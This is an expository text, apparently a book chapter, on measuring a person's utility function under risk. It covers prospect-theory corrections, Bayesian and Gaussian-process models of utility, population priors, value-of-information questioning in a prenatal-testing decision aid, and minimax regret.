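In *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) propose using prospect theory to infer a person's utilities from her answers, and then using expected utility theory to decide what she should do. They reason that measuring utilities requires describing how people behave, which expected utility theory does badly, even if it is the right theory of how to choose.

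We can try this on our person's certainty equivalent of $25,000 for the coin toss. The other answers we gave her earlier were those of someone who takes probabilities at face value. Suppose instead that she weights them as Tversky and Kahneman's median student does. Then

u(25) = w(0.5) × u(100) ≈ 0.421,

and on a power curve (25/100)^a = 0.421, so a = ln 0.421 / ln 0.25 ≈ 0.62. Without the correction, we got 0.50. Part of her reluctance to gamble comes from how she treats the probability, and the uncorrected calculation attributes all of it to the curve.

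The standard gamble needs a correction for loss aversion as well. If she treats the sure sum x as her reference point, she is indifferent when the weighted gain equals the weighted loss:

w⁺(p) × [1 − u(x)] = λ × w⁻(1 − p) × u(x),

where w⁺ and w⁻ are the weights for gains and losses. Rearranging gives

u(x) = w⁺(p) / [w⁺(p) + λ × w⁻(1 − p)].

For losses, the median γ was 0.69. With these values, the person in our example would say that $25,000 is as good as a 70% chance of $100,000. Taken at face value, her two answers imply that u(25) is 0.50 and 0.70, but after correction both imply 0.42.

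Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker report that their correction removed the gap between the two methods in an experiment. In a harder test, Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005, *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*) had 65 Spanish economics students value two health states by five methods, in separate sessions at least a week apart. They compared the methods in pairs, using three lengths of life for each state, which gave 60 comparisons. Under expected utility theory, with each year of life counting equally, 44 of the 60 comparisons showed significant differences. Prospect theory with the 1992 values reduced this to 33. Using values fitted to the students' own answers reduced it to 15, but that overstates the theory's success because the researchers chose those values to make the methods agree.

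The 1992 values also tended to overcorrect the standard gamble, often leaving its utilities below those from certainty equivalents. The fitted values of γ for gains ranged from 0.73 to 0.95, which means less probability weighting than Tversky and Kahneman found. If our person's γ were in that range, her exponent would be between 0.50 and 0.55, and correcting it to 0.62 would be less accurate than leaving it uncorrected. The loss-aversion parameter, λ, matters even more. Setting it to 1 raises the utility of $25,000 implied by her answer of 70% from 0.42 to 0.62.

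So a questioner would do better to measure these parameters for each person than to borrow them. In *Fast and Simple Adaptive Elicitations*, Bertani, Diecidue and colleagues tested a way to do this with 71 people. Participants repeatedly chose between a sure sum and a gamble that paid either €120 or €10. The procedure stopped once it had narrowed the person's weighting function to a small band, which took about ten questions on average. The method assumes that utility is linear over such small sums, so that it can attribute all of a person's risk attitude to weighting. The basic version also assumes that people make no mistakes.

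Another option is to ask questions that need less correction. Bleichrodt and colleagues found no significant difference between their two methods that compared one gamble with another, even under expected utility theory. McCord and de Neufville's lottery equivalents also compare two gambles. The questioner might ask our person what chance of $100,000 is as good as a 50% chance of $50,000. If she says 35%, then 0.5 × u(50) = 0.35, so u(50) is 0.70. Neither option is certain, so the special appeal of certainty doesn't affect her answer, although Wakker and Deneffe note that some distortion from weighting remains.

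### A narrow posterior in the wrong place

The Bayesian method doesn't correct these biases automatically. Suppose our person's true exponent is 0.62 and she weights probabilities with γ = 0.61. An assistant learns about her by asking 16 questions, each for her certainty equivalent for an even chance of some prize or nothing. On average she names a quarter of the prize, whatever its size. If the assistant's model leaves out probability weighting, every answer points to an exponent of about 0.50.

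Suppose also that the exponent estimated from a single answer has a standard deviation of 0.08 because of random error. With a flat prior, 16 independent answers give a posterior with a standard deviation of 0.02 and a 95% interval from 0.46 to 0.54. The true value, 0.62, is about six standard deviations from the centre. Another 48 questions of the same kind would halve the interval's width without moving it towards the true value.

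The assistant would also predict her behaviour badly. Its posterior would give a 95% probability that she values a 5% chance of $100,000 at between $150 and $390, but she would actually say about $3,900. One question with a different probability would have revealed the problem, but an assistant that has asked only about even chances has no evidence of it.

This matters in AI because software that elicits preferences usually assumes that people obey expected utility theory, as Hines (2011) observes in *A Study in Preference Elicitation under Uncertainty*. Hines shows that the standard process can fail when users behave as prospect theory describes, and designs questions that work for them.

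A better model would treat both a and γ as unknown. A certainty equivalent for an even chance of $100,000 cannot separate them, since a = 0.50 with no weighting and a = 0.62 with γ = 0.61 both predict $25,000. Asking about a 25% chance of $100,000 would separate them, because the first pair predicts $6,250 and the second about $13,800.

### Is the weighting a mistake?

Correcting for probability weighting can lead an assistant to overrule the person it serves. With an exponent of 0.62 and probabilities taken at face value, the coin toss is worth about $33,000 to our person. If someone offered her $30,000 for it, an assistant using the corrected utilities would refuse on her behalf. She would have accepted, since she finds the toss only as good as $25,000. The assistant can justify overruling her only if the weighting is an error that she would want it to remove.

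Allais didn't think his choices were errors. Someone who turns down a certain million and wins nothing will feel a loss that someone who only ever had an 11% chance of winning will not. An expected utility theorist can account for this by treating "nothing, after turning down a million" as a separate outcome with a lower utility. But if every regret counts as a separate outcome, almost any choices will fit the theory, and the questioner has many more utilities to measure.

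The philosopher Lara Buchak defends such choices without redescribing the outcomes. Buchak argues that someone who values every extra dollar equally might still reasonably take less than $50,000 for the coin toss, because she cares more about what she is guaranteed than about what she might win. In her risk-weighted expected utility theory, a gamble that gives x with probability p and a worse outcome y otherwise has the value

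u(y) + r(p) × [u(x) − u(y)],

where r is a function that expresses the person's own attitude to risk. If r(p) = p², for example, the typical Allais choices are consistent whenever $5 million has between about 1.2 and 3 times the utility of $1 million.

For gambles that involve only gains, this is the same formula as prospect theory's, with r in place of w. Our person's answers therefore cannot tell us which account is right. They disagree about what an assistant should do with those answers, as two of her options show:

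| How the assistant decides | Exponent | Value of the coin toss | Value of a 5% chance of $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, uncorrected | 0.50 | $25,000 | $250 |
| Expected utility, corrected | 0.62 | $33,000 | $830 |
| Weighting kept as part of what she wants | 0.62 | $25,000 | $3,900 |

The usual argument against keeping the weights is that they can make a person abandon her own plans. Suppose someone has r(p) = p² and $5 million has twice the utility of $1 million for her. In the first Allais choice, she prefers the certain $1 million. But suppose a draw first settles whether the 89% event, in which both options pay $1 million, has happened. If it hasn't, she chooses between $1 million and a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million, and she prefers the gamble. She would therefore pay to rule out the gamble before the draw, then pay to get it back afterwards. A defender of Buchak's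 theory can reply that she should evaluate the whole plan at the start and then stick to it.

The case for removing loss aversion is stronger. Whether an outcome counts as a gain or a loss depends on the reference point, which a questioner can move by rewording the question. A person may endorse her reluctance to give up a guarantee, but it is hard to see why she would want her decisions to depend on which number the questioner held fixed. The case for removing the overweighting of small probabilities falls between these two. Buchak's formula permits such overweighting, but a concern for what is guaranteed does not justify paying $3,900 for a 5% chance of $100,000.

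The best way to correct a particular person's answers may be to discuss them with her. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker recommend their formulas only when the questioner can't discuss the biases with the person. An interviewer could show our person that her answers imply both 0.50 and 0.70 for the same sum and ask which she wants to revise. The interviewer could also show her the table above, and she might decide she would rather have the $30,000.

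### Preferences that the question creates

So far we have assumed that our person has a utility function and that her answers distort it. Some psychologists doubt this. In experiments by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, people put a higher price on one gamble than on another, then chose the lower-priced one when offered both. One explanation is that people pay most attention to the part of a gamble that matches the form of the answer, so asking for a price makes them think about the prizes. On this view, people often have no settled preference until someone asks, and the question helps to create one.

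Evidence from utility measurement partly supports this. Lenert and colleagues found that different search procedures produced different utilities, which didn't converge with repetition. None of the theories that Bleichrodt and colleagues tested explained all the differences between their five methods. Tversky and Kahneman found that even with the same method, participants' certainty equivalents for the same gamble had an average correlation of only 0.55 between sessions.

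But the answers do follow a pattern. In the same experiment, 22 of the 25 students avoided risk for likely gains and sought it for unlikely ones, and did the reverse for losses, as prospect theory predicts. Our person will always prefer $50,000 to $20,000, and any reasonable method will probably find that her utility curve flattens, though the second decimal place of the exponent may depend on the method.

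Someone who makes the Allais choices has no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, because her choices violate the axioms that such a function requires. A designer who refers to her "true" utility function must therefore define it. It could be the function that best predicts her choices once the model allows for probability weighting and loss aversion, or the one she would settle on after seeing and resolving her inconsistencies. These may differ, and an assistant meant to act in her interest has more reason to aim for the second. But she may resolve the inconsistencies differently depending on how the interviewer presents them, so even a long interview may leave a range of functions, any of which she could accept as her own.

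## Turning the answers into a probability distribution over utility functions

To get a posterior from a person's answers, the questioner needs a prior over utility functions and a response model, which gives the likelihood of each answer.

### Three curves and one answer

Suppose again that our person's utility is (x/100)^a and that a is 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0, each with prior probability one third. Given the choice between a sure $30,000 and the coin toss for $100,000, she takes the $30,000. We assume she takes the 50% at face value, or the questioner has already corrected for probability weighting.

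Earlier we let her choose against her own utilities one time in ten, however far apart the options were. Real people make fewer mistakes when one option is much better, and a logistic response model allows for this:

P(she takes the sure sum) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [u(30) − 0.5])).

Here 0.5 is the expected utility of the toss, and β, the precision, measures how reliably she picks the option with higher utility. We set β to 10, so she picks the better option 73% of the time when the two utilities differ by 0.1, and 95% of the time when they differ by 0.3.

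| Exponent | u(30) | Chance that she takes the $30,000 | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

The last column is each chance times the prior of one third, rescaled to sum to 1.

On the most probable curve, u(30) is 0.70. The posterior mean, which weights all three values by their probabilities, is 0.61. A questioner who kept only the most probable curve would ignore a 46% chance that her utility for $30,000 is 0.55 or less. Keeping only the mean would also discard the spread, and the spread can change what an assistant should do for her.

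If she next takes the toss over a sure $20,000, repeating the calculation from the new probabilities gives 0.29, 0.55 and 0.16. The middle curve is now the most probable, and the mean of u(30) falls to 0.55. A point estimate would have switched from one curve to another after this single answer.

### How reliable the answers are

The posterior depends heavily on β. At β = 1, where she chooses almost at random, her first answer gives probabilities of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, so the questioner learns very little. At β = 100, it gives 0.50, 0.50 and practically zero. That rules out the straight line but doesn't distinguish between the other two curves, because someone with either of them would almost certainly take the $30,000.

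We also can't interpret a value of β without knowing the scale of the utilities. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) applies the logistic formula to raw powers of the payoff, x^a, without rescaling them. In thousands of dollars, the utility gap between the sure $30,000 and the toss is then 20 for a person with a = 1 and about 0.8 for a person with a = 0.3. At the same β, the first person would hardly ever make a mistake, while the second often would. Fixing u(0) at 0 and u(100) at 1 for every curve avoids this problem, so normalisation matters for comparing curves as well as for averaging them. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* also fits a version that divides the utility gap by a measure of how different the two lotteries are, so that people make more mistakes when the options are hard to compare.

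There is no agreed best response model. *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models* (2024) fitted five to the choices of 253 people, and none clearly outperformed the others. Three participants always chose the less risky lottery and, when both options were sure sums, the smaller one. The models could fit these choices perfectly by treating the three as extremely risk-loving people who always choose the opposite of what they want. A prior that makes such reversed choices very unlikely would prevent this. The models would then fit those three people badly, but the questioner could at least see from the bad fit that something had gone wrong in the interview.

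Choices can also look noisy because a person finds the options incomparable. Benavoli and colleagues prove that someone who must choose between such options will look imperfectly rational to the system learning from her, since she may choose differently on different days. A logistic model would treat these differences as careless mistakes. Repeating the question would then make the model's estimate of her preference more precise, even though she has no preference between the options.

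Since the questioner rarely knows β, it needs a prior as well. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), which infers the preferences of language models from their decisions, uses the general form. With θ for the preferences, ψ for the response model and D for the choices,

p(θ, ψ | D) ∝ p(D | θ, ψ) × p(θ) × p(ψ),

and adding up over all values of ψ leaves a posterior on θ alone. Suppose that β is equally likely to be 1 or 10. Our person's choice of the $30,000 then gives the three exponents probabilities of 0.46, 0.36 and 0.18, a wider spread than before, because she may have chosen carelessly. It says almost nothing about β itself. But if the questioner repeats the question and she takes the toss this time, the probability that β is 1 rises to 62%.

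Two values of β and three of a make six combinations, few enough to sum by hand. When both are continuous, software usually draws samples instead. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which the language-model study used, starts from some pair of values and repeatedly proposes small random changes. It accepts any change that raises the product of prior and likelihood. If a change would cut the product to a third, it accepts with probability one third and otherwise keeps the current pair. In the long run it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability, so the values of a it visits, ignoring β, are a sample from the posterior on a.

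### Priors from other people

Other people's answers are a better guide to a stranger's exponent than assigning equal probability to 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0. A hierarchical model uses those answers by assuming that each person's exponent comes from a population distribution whose mean and spread are also unknown. *Learning to Represent Individual Differences for Choice Decision Making* (2025) fits such a model to choices between gambles, with one risk parameter per person and a logistic-type response. The questioner still needs priors for the population mean and spread, but these can be vague. For example, *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2019) allows the population's mean risk aversion to range from −2.5 (strongly risk seeking) to 2.5 (strongly risk averse).

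This pulls each person's estimate towards the population average, more strongly when she has given few answers. Suppose that exponents in the population have a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.20, and that our person's choices alone give an estimate of 0.50 with a standard error of 0.20. The two sources are equally informative, so the posterior mean is 0.60, halfway between 0.70 and 0.50. If four times as many choices gave the same estimate, its standard error would be 0.10 and the posterior mean would be 0.54. *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (2024) gives the usual reason for this approach, that it reduces overfitting and so improves predictions on new data.

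That benefit is an average over many people. Someone whose preferences are truly unusual gets a worse estimate until she has answered enough questions to outweigh the population data. Chajewska and Koller suggest using the population model to detect such people and asking them extra questions to check whether their unusual answers were mistakes.

Their own model allows for distinct types of people. If half the population had exponents near 0.4 and the other half near 1.0, a single bell curve would be centred on 0.7 and would pull everyone towards a value that hardly anybody has. A mixture of Gaussians gives each type its own bell curve. Chajewska and Koller apply this to medical outcomes with several attributes, writing each utility as a sum of smaller functions of a few attributes each. For a person of type t, the parameters w of those functions have a normal distribution with mean μₜ and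 covariance Σₜ, and the utilities she reports are

u = Aₜw + noise,

where the matrix Aₜ adds the pieces together for each outcome. Given her reported utilities and her type, the posterior on w is again normal, and its covariance shows how uncertain the estimate is. Nobody knows in advance who belongs to which type, so the program alternates between estimating each person's type from the current bell curves and refitting the curves to those estimates.

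Chajewska and Koller fitted the model to 51 women who had each valued 22 outcomes of prenatal testing, and treated the outcomes nobody had asked about as missing data. Models with three types scored better than those with one or two, both for standard-gamble answers and for ratings on a scale. This is weak evidence that there are three kinds of patient. In tests on artificial data with two types, the program always produced the same pair of structures from 10 to 100 simulated people, whatever the true structures were. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 people to get the structure right or nearly right. The evidence is stronger for pulling each person's estimates towards the population, which in further simulations brought them closer to the true values than fitting that person's answers alone.

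### A distribution over whole curves

A power curve has one parameter to learn, and if her utility has some other shape, more answers will make the estimate of that parameter more precise but the curve will still be wrong. A Gaussian process instead puts a distribution on the whole curve. It treats her utilities for any set of amounts as jointly normal, with a mean function for the general trend and a higher correlation between utilities for closer amounts.

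Gu, Bhattacharjya and Subramanian (2020), in *GaSPing for Utility*, use this model to estimate utilities from points that a questioner has already obtained by standard gambles, trade-offs or any other method. They write

u(x) = m(x) + z(x),

where m(x) is a simple trend, such as an unknown multiple of the square root of x, and z(x) is a smooth departure from it with variance σ². For two amounts a distance d apart, the correlation between their departures is

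c(d) = (1 + √5d/γ + 5d²/(3γ²)) × exp(−√5d/γ),

which statisticians call the Matérn 5/2 kernel. The range γ determines how far information carries. If γ is $50,000, the correlation is 0.83 for amounts $25,000 apart, 0.52 at $50,000 and 0.14 at $100,000.

As an example, we use our person's three known points, u(0) = 0, u(25) = 0.5 and u(100) = 1. Let the trend be the straight line x/100, with σ = 0.2 and γ = 50. Of the three points, only u(25) is off the line, 0.25 above it. The formula for the posterior mean gives that departure a weight of 1.11 at $50,000, so the estimate of u(50) is 0.5 + 1.11 × 0.25 ≈ 0.78. The weight is more than 1 because the departure rises from zero at $0 to 0.25 at $25,000, and a smooth curve keeps rising for a while after that. The standard deviation is 0.08, and the 95% interval runs from 0.62 to 0.94, which includes both of our earlier guesses, 0.67 from straight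 lines and 0.71 from the power curve.

We fixed σ and the trend by hand. Gu and colleagues instead average over them, using a prior designed to have little influence, which replaces the normal distribution with a wider Student's t-distribution. They can't do the same for γ because the integral has no closed form, so they use its most probable value. Their intervals therefore leave out the uncertainty about how far each point informs the curve around it. That uncertainty could be large with half a dozen points. When the answers are consistent, the posterior mean passes through all of them. When they are inconsistent, Gu and colleagues add an independent error to each point, so the posterior mean no longer has to pass through every answer.

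Curves drawn from this process have a second derivative, unlike the random paths behind straight-line interpolation. The derivative of a Gaussian process is another Gaussian process, so the answers also give a posterior on u''(x). Where the curve slopes upward, a negative u'' means the person avoids risk, so this is a posterior on her risk attitude at each amount. In our example, the probability that u'' is negative at $50,000 is only about 76%, because her answer about the coin toss shows that the curve bends downward overall between nothing and $100,000, but not where. Finding the size of the Arrow–Pratt measure, −u''/u', would also require the posterior on the slope.

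Gu and colleagues tested the method on real people and on simulated people whose utility functions were power curves. The table gives mean squared errors, in millionths, at amounts that were not in the data used for fitting.

| Test | Gaussian process | Straight lines | Fitted exponential curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 7 exact points, a = 0.7 | 0.28 | 9.5 | 560 |
| Simulated, 7 exact points, a = 2.5 | 5.0 | 380 | 690 |
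| Simulated, 10 noisy points, a = 0.7 | 9.7 | 18 | 560 |
| Simulated, 10 noisy points, a = 2.5 | 130 | 190 | 690 |
| 48 real people, losses | 890 | 970 | 1,700 |
| 48 real people, gains | 74 | 82 | 110 |

The Gaussian process is many times more accurate than straight lines when the answers are exact, but less than twice as accurate when they contain noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. That noise is much smaller than the differences of 0.10 to 0.15 that Lenert and colleagues produced by changing the order of the questions.

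The real answers came from an earlier experiment based on prospect theory, with 11 assessed points per person for losses and 7 for gains. Gu and colleagues repeatedly hid 4 of the losses and 3 of the gains and predicted them from the rest. For losses, the squared error was 8.9 × 10⁻⁴ with the Gaussian process and 9.7 × 10⁻⁴ with straight lines, so the typical misses were about 0.030 and 0.031. The longer 2018 version of the paper calls this advantage marginal. Both methods did clearly better than the power and exponential curves, so the real data support using a flexible curve much more strongly than they support choosing the Gaussian process over straight lines. The 2018 version also reports that straight lines did better when the true curve was a strongly bent exponential and there were only four points, because the Gaussian process was using the wrong trend and had too little data to overcome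 it.

The Gaussian process had a clearer advantage in recovering risk attitudes. Gu and colleagues simulated people whose utility curves bent the same way throughout, took 15 noisy points from each curve, and classified a curve as bending one way if more than two thirds of it appeared to. Joining the points with straight lines mostly led to a classification of "mixed", because comparing the slopes on either side of a point magnifies the error in that point. The Gaussian process uses all the points at once, and it classified most of the curves correctly.

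### Making sure that more money is better

This model allows the utility curve to turn downward. In our example, the posterior for $75,000 has a mean of 0.89 and a standard deviation of 0.09, which gives about a 10% chance that $75,000 is worth more to her than $100,000. Gu and colleagues leave a monotonic version to future work.

Power curves with a positive exponent always rise, so the problem arises only with flexible models. *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2018) discourages falling curves by using an upward-sloping trend and adding invented comparisons in which the best possible item beats each item the user sees and the worst possible item loses to each. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning* (2023) describes a stricter approach that treats a positive slope at each chosen point as an extra observation.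 But as *Could It Have Fit Anything?* (2026) warns, a restriction at some points may not hold between them. A questioner could also discard every sampled curve that falls anywhere on a fine grid, which is simple but wasteful when most curves fall.

Sometimes a person's answers themselves imply that utility falls as outcomes improve. *The Utility of Reliability and Survival* (2009) notes that this can happen when every question compares a sure outcome with a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. Using gambles between neighbouring outcomes makes it less likely but doesn't rule it out. A model that assumes noisy responses and a rising utility curve will treat a small fall as an error.

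The questioner can also skip the assessed points and infer the distribution directly from the choices. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, 2024) starts with a person who never makes mistakes, so each choice rules out every utility curve that contradicts it. Other versions add random error, or a threshold below which the person can't tell two options apart. In one example, Alice compares pairs of room temperatures. After 19 comparisons, it is still unclear from the model whether she prefers 20°C to 18°C. After 40, the model gives a probability close to 1 that she does, though she has never compared those two temperatures.

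Alice's comparisons involve no gambles, so we learn only how she ranks the outcomes. The same calculation also works for gambles. When our person takes the $30,000 over the toss, we learn that u(30) − 0.5u(100) − 0.5u(0) is positive. Like "u(20) − u(18) is positive", this is a linear inequality in the heights of the curve.

### Noise, other people and ignorance

A distribution over utilities can be wide because a person answers inconsistently, because people differ from one another, or because the questioner does not yet know a particular person's utilities. More answers from that person reduce only the last of these.

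The survey's utilities are for the SF-6D, a questionnaire that distinguishes 18,000 states of health. Nobody could value them all. Kharroubi, O'Hagan and Brazier (2005), in *Estimating Utilities from individual health preference data*, had valuations of 249 states from 611 people and used a Gaussian process to produce a posterior for all 18,000. Kharroubi (2022), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Approach for Modeling SF-6D Health State Utility Scores*, applied the same model to standard-gamble answers from 126 people at a university in Beirut. Person j's answer for state i is

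yᵢⱼ = 1 − αⱼ × [1 − u(xᵢ)] + εᵢⱼ.

The function u gives the population's median utility for each state, and the Gaussian process represents the questioner's uncertainty about it. Each person has their own multiplier αⱼ. For someone with an αⱼ of 2, every state is twice as far below full health as it is at the median. The error εᵢⱼ is the noise in one answer.

For health state 614434, the posterior for the average utility has a mean of 0.58 and a standard deviation of 0.027. Individual valuations of that state have a standard deviation of 0.265, about ten times as large. A health service setting priorities for a population can use the narrow distribution. An assistant advising one patient who has answered no questions needs the wide one, minus whatever part of its spread is noise, because the narrow one would make it nearly certain of her utility.

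Researchers can reuse a population's distribution for new people if they keep these parts separate. *Valuation of preference-based measures* used British valuations as the prior for analysing 4,596 standard-gamble answers from 582 people in Hong Kong. If the two populations differ, such a prior needs to be wide enough for the new answers to override it.

### Checking the posterior

A questioner can test the calculation on simulated answers. The software draws an exponent from the prior, simulates a person's answers, computes a 90% interval for the exponent, and repeats this thousands of times. If the program is correct, about 90% of the intervals will contain the exponent that produced the answers. This test can't show whether real people follow the response model, because the model itself generates the simulated answers.

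With a real person, nobody can look up the true utility function, so the questioner has to test the posterior by predicting answers. After our person's first choice, the three-curve posterior gave a 44% chance that she would take the toss over $20,000. One answer can't confirm or refute that, but over many people and questions, about 44% of the predictions made with that probability should come true. The held-out gambles used for this test should also differ in kind from the ones used for fitting, because questions about even chances alone, as we saw, can hide probability weighting.

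For numerical answers, such as certainty equivalents, the corresponding test is coverage, which checks whether 90% intervals contain about 90% of the held-out answers. A single interview has too few answers for this test. Even if the intervals are perfectly calibrated and the errors are independent, 16 or fewer of 20 answers will fall inside them about 13% of the time, so a questioner has to pool answers from many people. Squared error can't replace this test, because a method can predict well on average and still give intervals that are far too narrow. Gu and colleagues show this for straight-line interpolation on a wavy test curve, where the 95% intervals covered much less than 95% of the curve, but they judged their own method on the 48 people by squared error alone.

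Intervals also have to be for the right quantity. In Kharroubi's results, the average valuation lies more than two posterior standard deviations from the model's estimate for about a fifth of the states, where we would expect a twentieth. Sampling error probably explains most of the excess, because each average comes from only about 18 people and has a sampling error of up to 0.06. It doesn't explain the result for the mildest state in the survey, which people valued at 0.89 on average and the model at 0.94. People largely agreed on that state, so the difference is well outside the combined error. The main comparison between models also needs caution, because the typical errors of 0.035 for the Gaussian process and 0.061 for a standard additive model are for the states used in fitting. Kharroubi reports that the Gaussian process also did better on held-out states, however.

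The questioner can check how much the prior matters by changing it and repeating the calculation. If we had thought that most people are nearly indifferent to risk, we might have given the exponents 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0 prior probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Our person's first choice would then have changed these to 0.25, 0.54 and 0.21, and the most probable curve would have been different from the one we found with the original prior. In the Gaussian process, halving σ from 0.2 to 0.1 halves the width of the interval for u(50) without any new answer. More answers usually reduce such differences, but they can't give any probability to a curve that the prior left out. If her exponent is really 0.7, a questioner who considers only 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0 will eventually become almost certain of one of the three.

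The prior matters most outside the range of the questions. At $1 million, the three power curves give utilities of 2.0, 3.2 and 10, on a scale where $100,000 has a utility of 1. Their posterior mean is about 3.0, and almost a quarter of it comes from the straight line, which has a probability of only 7%. The Gaussian process in our example does worse. This far from any answer, it returns to its trend, the straight line, and gives a 95% interval from 9.6 to 10.4, even though all her answers suggest that her curve flattens. Both results are extrapolations, because she has answered no questions about sums above $100,000. An assistant that has to decide about such sums should ask her first.

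## Choosing the next question, and when to stop

A question is worth asking only if its answer might lead to a better decision. Our person would tire of questions about gambles long before the posterior on her exponent became very narrow, and most of the precision gained by continuing would not affect anything an assistant did for her.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose an assistant has to choose for her between a sure $45,000 and a 60% chance of $100,000. It has asked her nothing so far, and gives the exponents 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0 a probability of one third each. The gamble has a utility of 0.6 whatever her exponent. The sure sum has a utility of 0.79, 0.67 or 0.45, which averages 0.64, so the assistant would take the sure sum. This is a mistake only if her exponent is 1.0, in which case she loses 0.15 in utility. The expected loss is therefore 0.15/3 = 0.05.

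The *value of information* of a question is the expected utility of the best choice after hearing the answer, averaged over the possible answers, minus the expected utility of the best choice now. For a yes-or-no question and possible decisions d,

VOI = P(yes) × max EU(d | yes) + P(no) × max EU(d | no) − max EU(d),

where each maximum is over d. A question is worth asking if its VOI is greater than its cost in time and effort.

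We assume for now that she never makes mistakes. Asking whether she prefers $30,000 or the coin toss separates the exponent 1.0 from the other two. If she takes the toss, the assistant switches to the gamble, and the expected loss disappears, so this question is worth 0.05. Replacing the $30,000 with $20,000 separates 0.3 from 0.5 and 1.0. If she takes the toss, 0.5 and 1.0 are equally likely, and the assistant switches to the gamble, which is right for 1.0 but wrong for 0.5. This question is worth only 0.026. Both questions split the three candidates into one and two, so they are equally informative about her exponent, but the first is worth nearly twice as much for this decision.

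Mistakes reduce both values, to 0.027 and 0.018 under the logistic response model with β = 10. On the middle curve, 0.027 is the difference in utility between $45,000 and about $48,700, so the first question is worth a minute of her time. If the sure sum were $65,000, it would be the better choice on all three curves, and a question that only distinguished between them would be worth nothing. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (2002) makes the general point that a system can safely ignore information about utilities if the improvement in the decision would not justify the effort of obtaining it.

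### The procedure step by step

Chajewska, Koller and Parr built this calculation into a procedure for advising patients. It starts from a prior based on the utilities of earlier patients and then repeats four steps.

1. **Find the best strategy.** A strategy specifies what to do at each stage, including after each possible test result. Its expected utility is a weighted sum of the utilities of the outcomes, so the program can replace each uncertain utility with its mean and solve the problem as if those means were the truth.
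2. **Estimate the expected loss.** The program draws many utility functions from the current distribution and finds the best strategy for each. It then averages how much worse the recommended strategy would be. If this average is below a chosen threshold, the program stops and makes its recommendation.
3. **Choose a question.** Otherwise, it looks for the outcome and the probability p with the highest value of information, and asks the patient a bound query about them.
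4. **Update.** The program rules out every utility function that contradicts her answer and returns to the first step.

Chajewska and colleagues prove that, if the utilities are independent of one another, the most valuable p is always one at which two strategies tie. If k strategies could be best for some value of the utility in question, the third step therefore has to check at most 2k − 1 values of p, rather than every number between 0 and 1. In the money example, the two options tie when u(45) = 0.6, so the best question about $45,000 is whether she prefers it to a 60% chance of $100,000, which is the decision she faces. A patient can rarely settle a medical decision so directly, because each strategy can lead to dozens of outcomes.

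The third step is *myopic*, meaning that it values each question as though it were the last. This can make a useful question look worthless. Suppose our person has given the two answers from the previous section, so the exponents have probabilities 0.29, 0.55 and 0.16. Asking her about $20,000 again has no myopic value, because the assistant would keep the sure $45,000 whatever she said. But if she were asked twice more and took the toss both times, the gamble would move slightly ahead. Planning the whole interview in advance would take such combinations into account, but there are usually too many possible sequences for this to be practical. The program uses the expected loss to decide when to stop, so a next question with no myopic value does not end the interview by itself.

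### The test on prenatal diagnosis

Chajewska and colleagues tested the procedure on a decision about prenatal testing. A pregnant woman can have one of two tests for chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome, or neither, and then decide whether to continue the pregnancy. Both tests can cause miscarriage. Chorionic villus sampling is riskier than amniocentesis, but is more accurate and doctors can do it earlier. Clinicians had often used one set of utilities for everyone, which led them to recommend testing to all women over 35. In the model, the best choice depended heavily on how a woman felt about miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome.

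The model had 108 outcomes. The data were the utilities of 51 pregnant women from an earlier study. Chajewska and colleagues estimated the prior from four fifths of the women, tested the procedure on the remaining fifth, and repeated this for each fifth and for every possible age of the mother. The table shows the results for two stopping thresholds, with ranges across ages.

| | Looser threshold | Threshold of 0.02 |
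|---|---|---|
| **Average number of questions** | 2.3–3.9 | 5.9–9.0 |
| **Most questions for any woman** | 16 | 16 |
| **Average loss after the last question** | 0.01–0.04 | 0.001–0.015 |
| **Largest loss for any woman** | 0.28 | 0.087 |

A full standard gamble for each outcome would have taken hundreds of choices. The questions were also fairly easy, because p was usually far from the woman's point of indifference. The average distance was 0.41 for the first question, 0.21 for the second and 0.13 for the third.

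Some recommendations were much worse than average. With the looser threshold, at least one woman's recommended strategy was worse for her than the best one by 0.28, more than a quarter of the distance between the worst and best outcomes. The threshold limits the average loss over the program's own distribution, so it offers little protection to a woman whose utilities are unlike those used to build the prior. On average, the predicted loss was usually higher than the actual loss, so the program tended to ask too many questions. But the answers came from utilities that the researchers already had on file. The procedure treats every answer as correct, so in a real interview one careless answer could rule out a woman's true utilities.

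The small database also meant that the prior had to be crude. The 108 utilities have 5,778 pairwise correlations, far too many to estimate from about 40 women, so Chajewska and colleagues used an uncorrelated Gaussian. The program therefore couldn't use an answer about one outcome involving Down's syndrome to update its estimates for the others, although the researchers thought it quite likely that a woman's utilities for such outcomes were related. A larger database might have shortened the interviews further.

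### Guarantees without probabilities

A designer with no database of earlier patients may not trust any prior. Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, judge decisions without one. Their program keeps the set of all utility functions that fit the answers, but assigns them no probabilities. The *regret* of a decision under one of these functions is how much worse it is than the best decision for that function. The program finds each decision's largest regret over the set and recommends the decision for which it is smallest.

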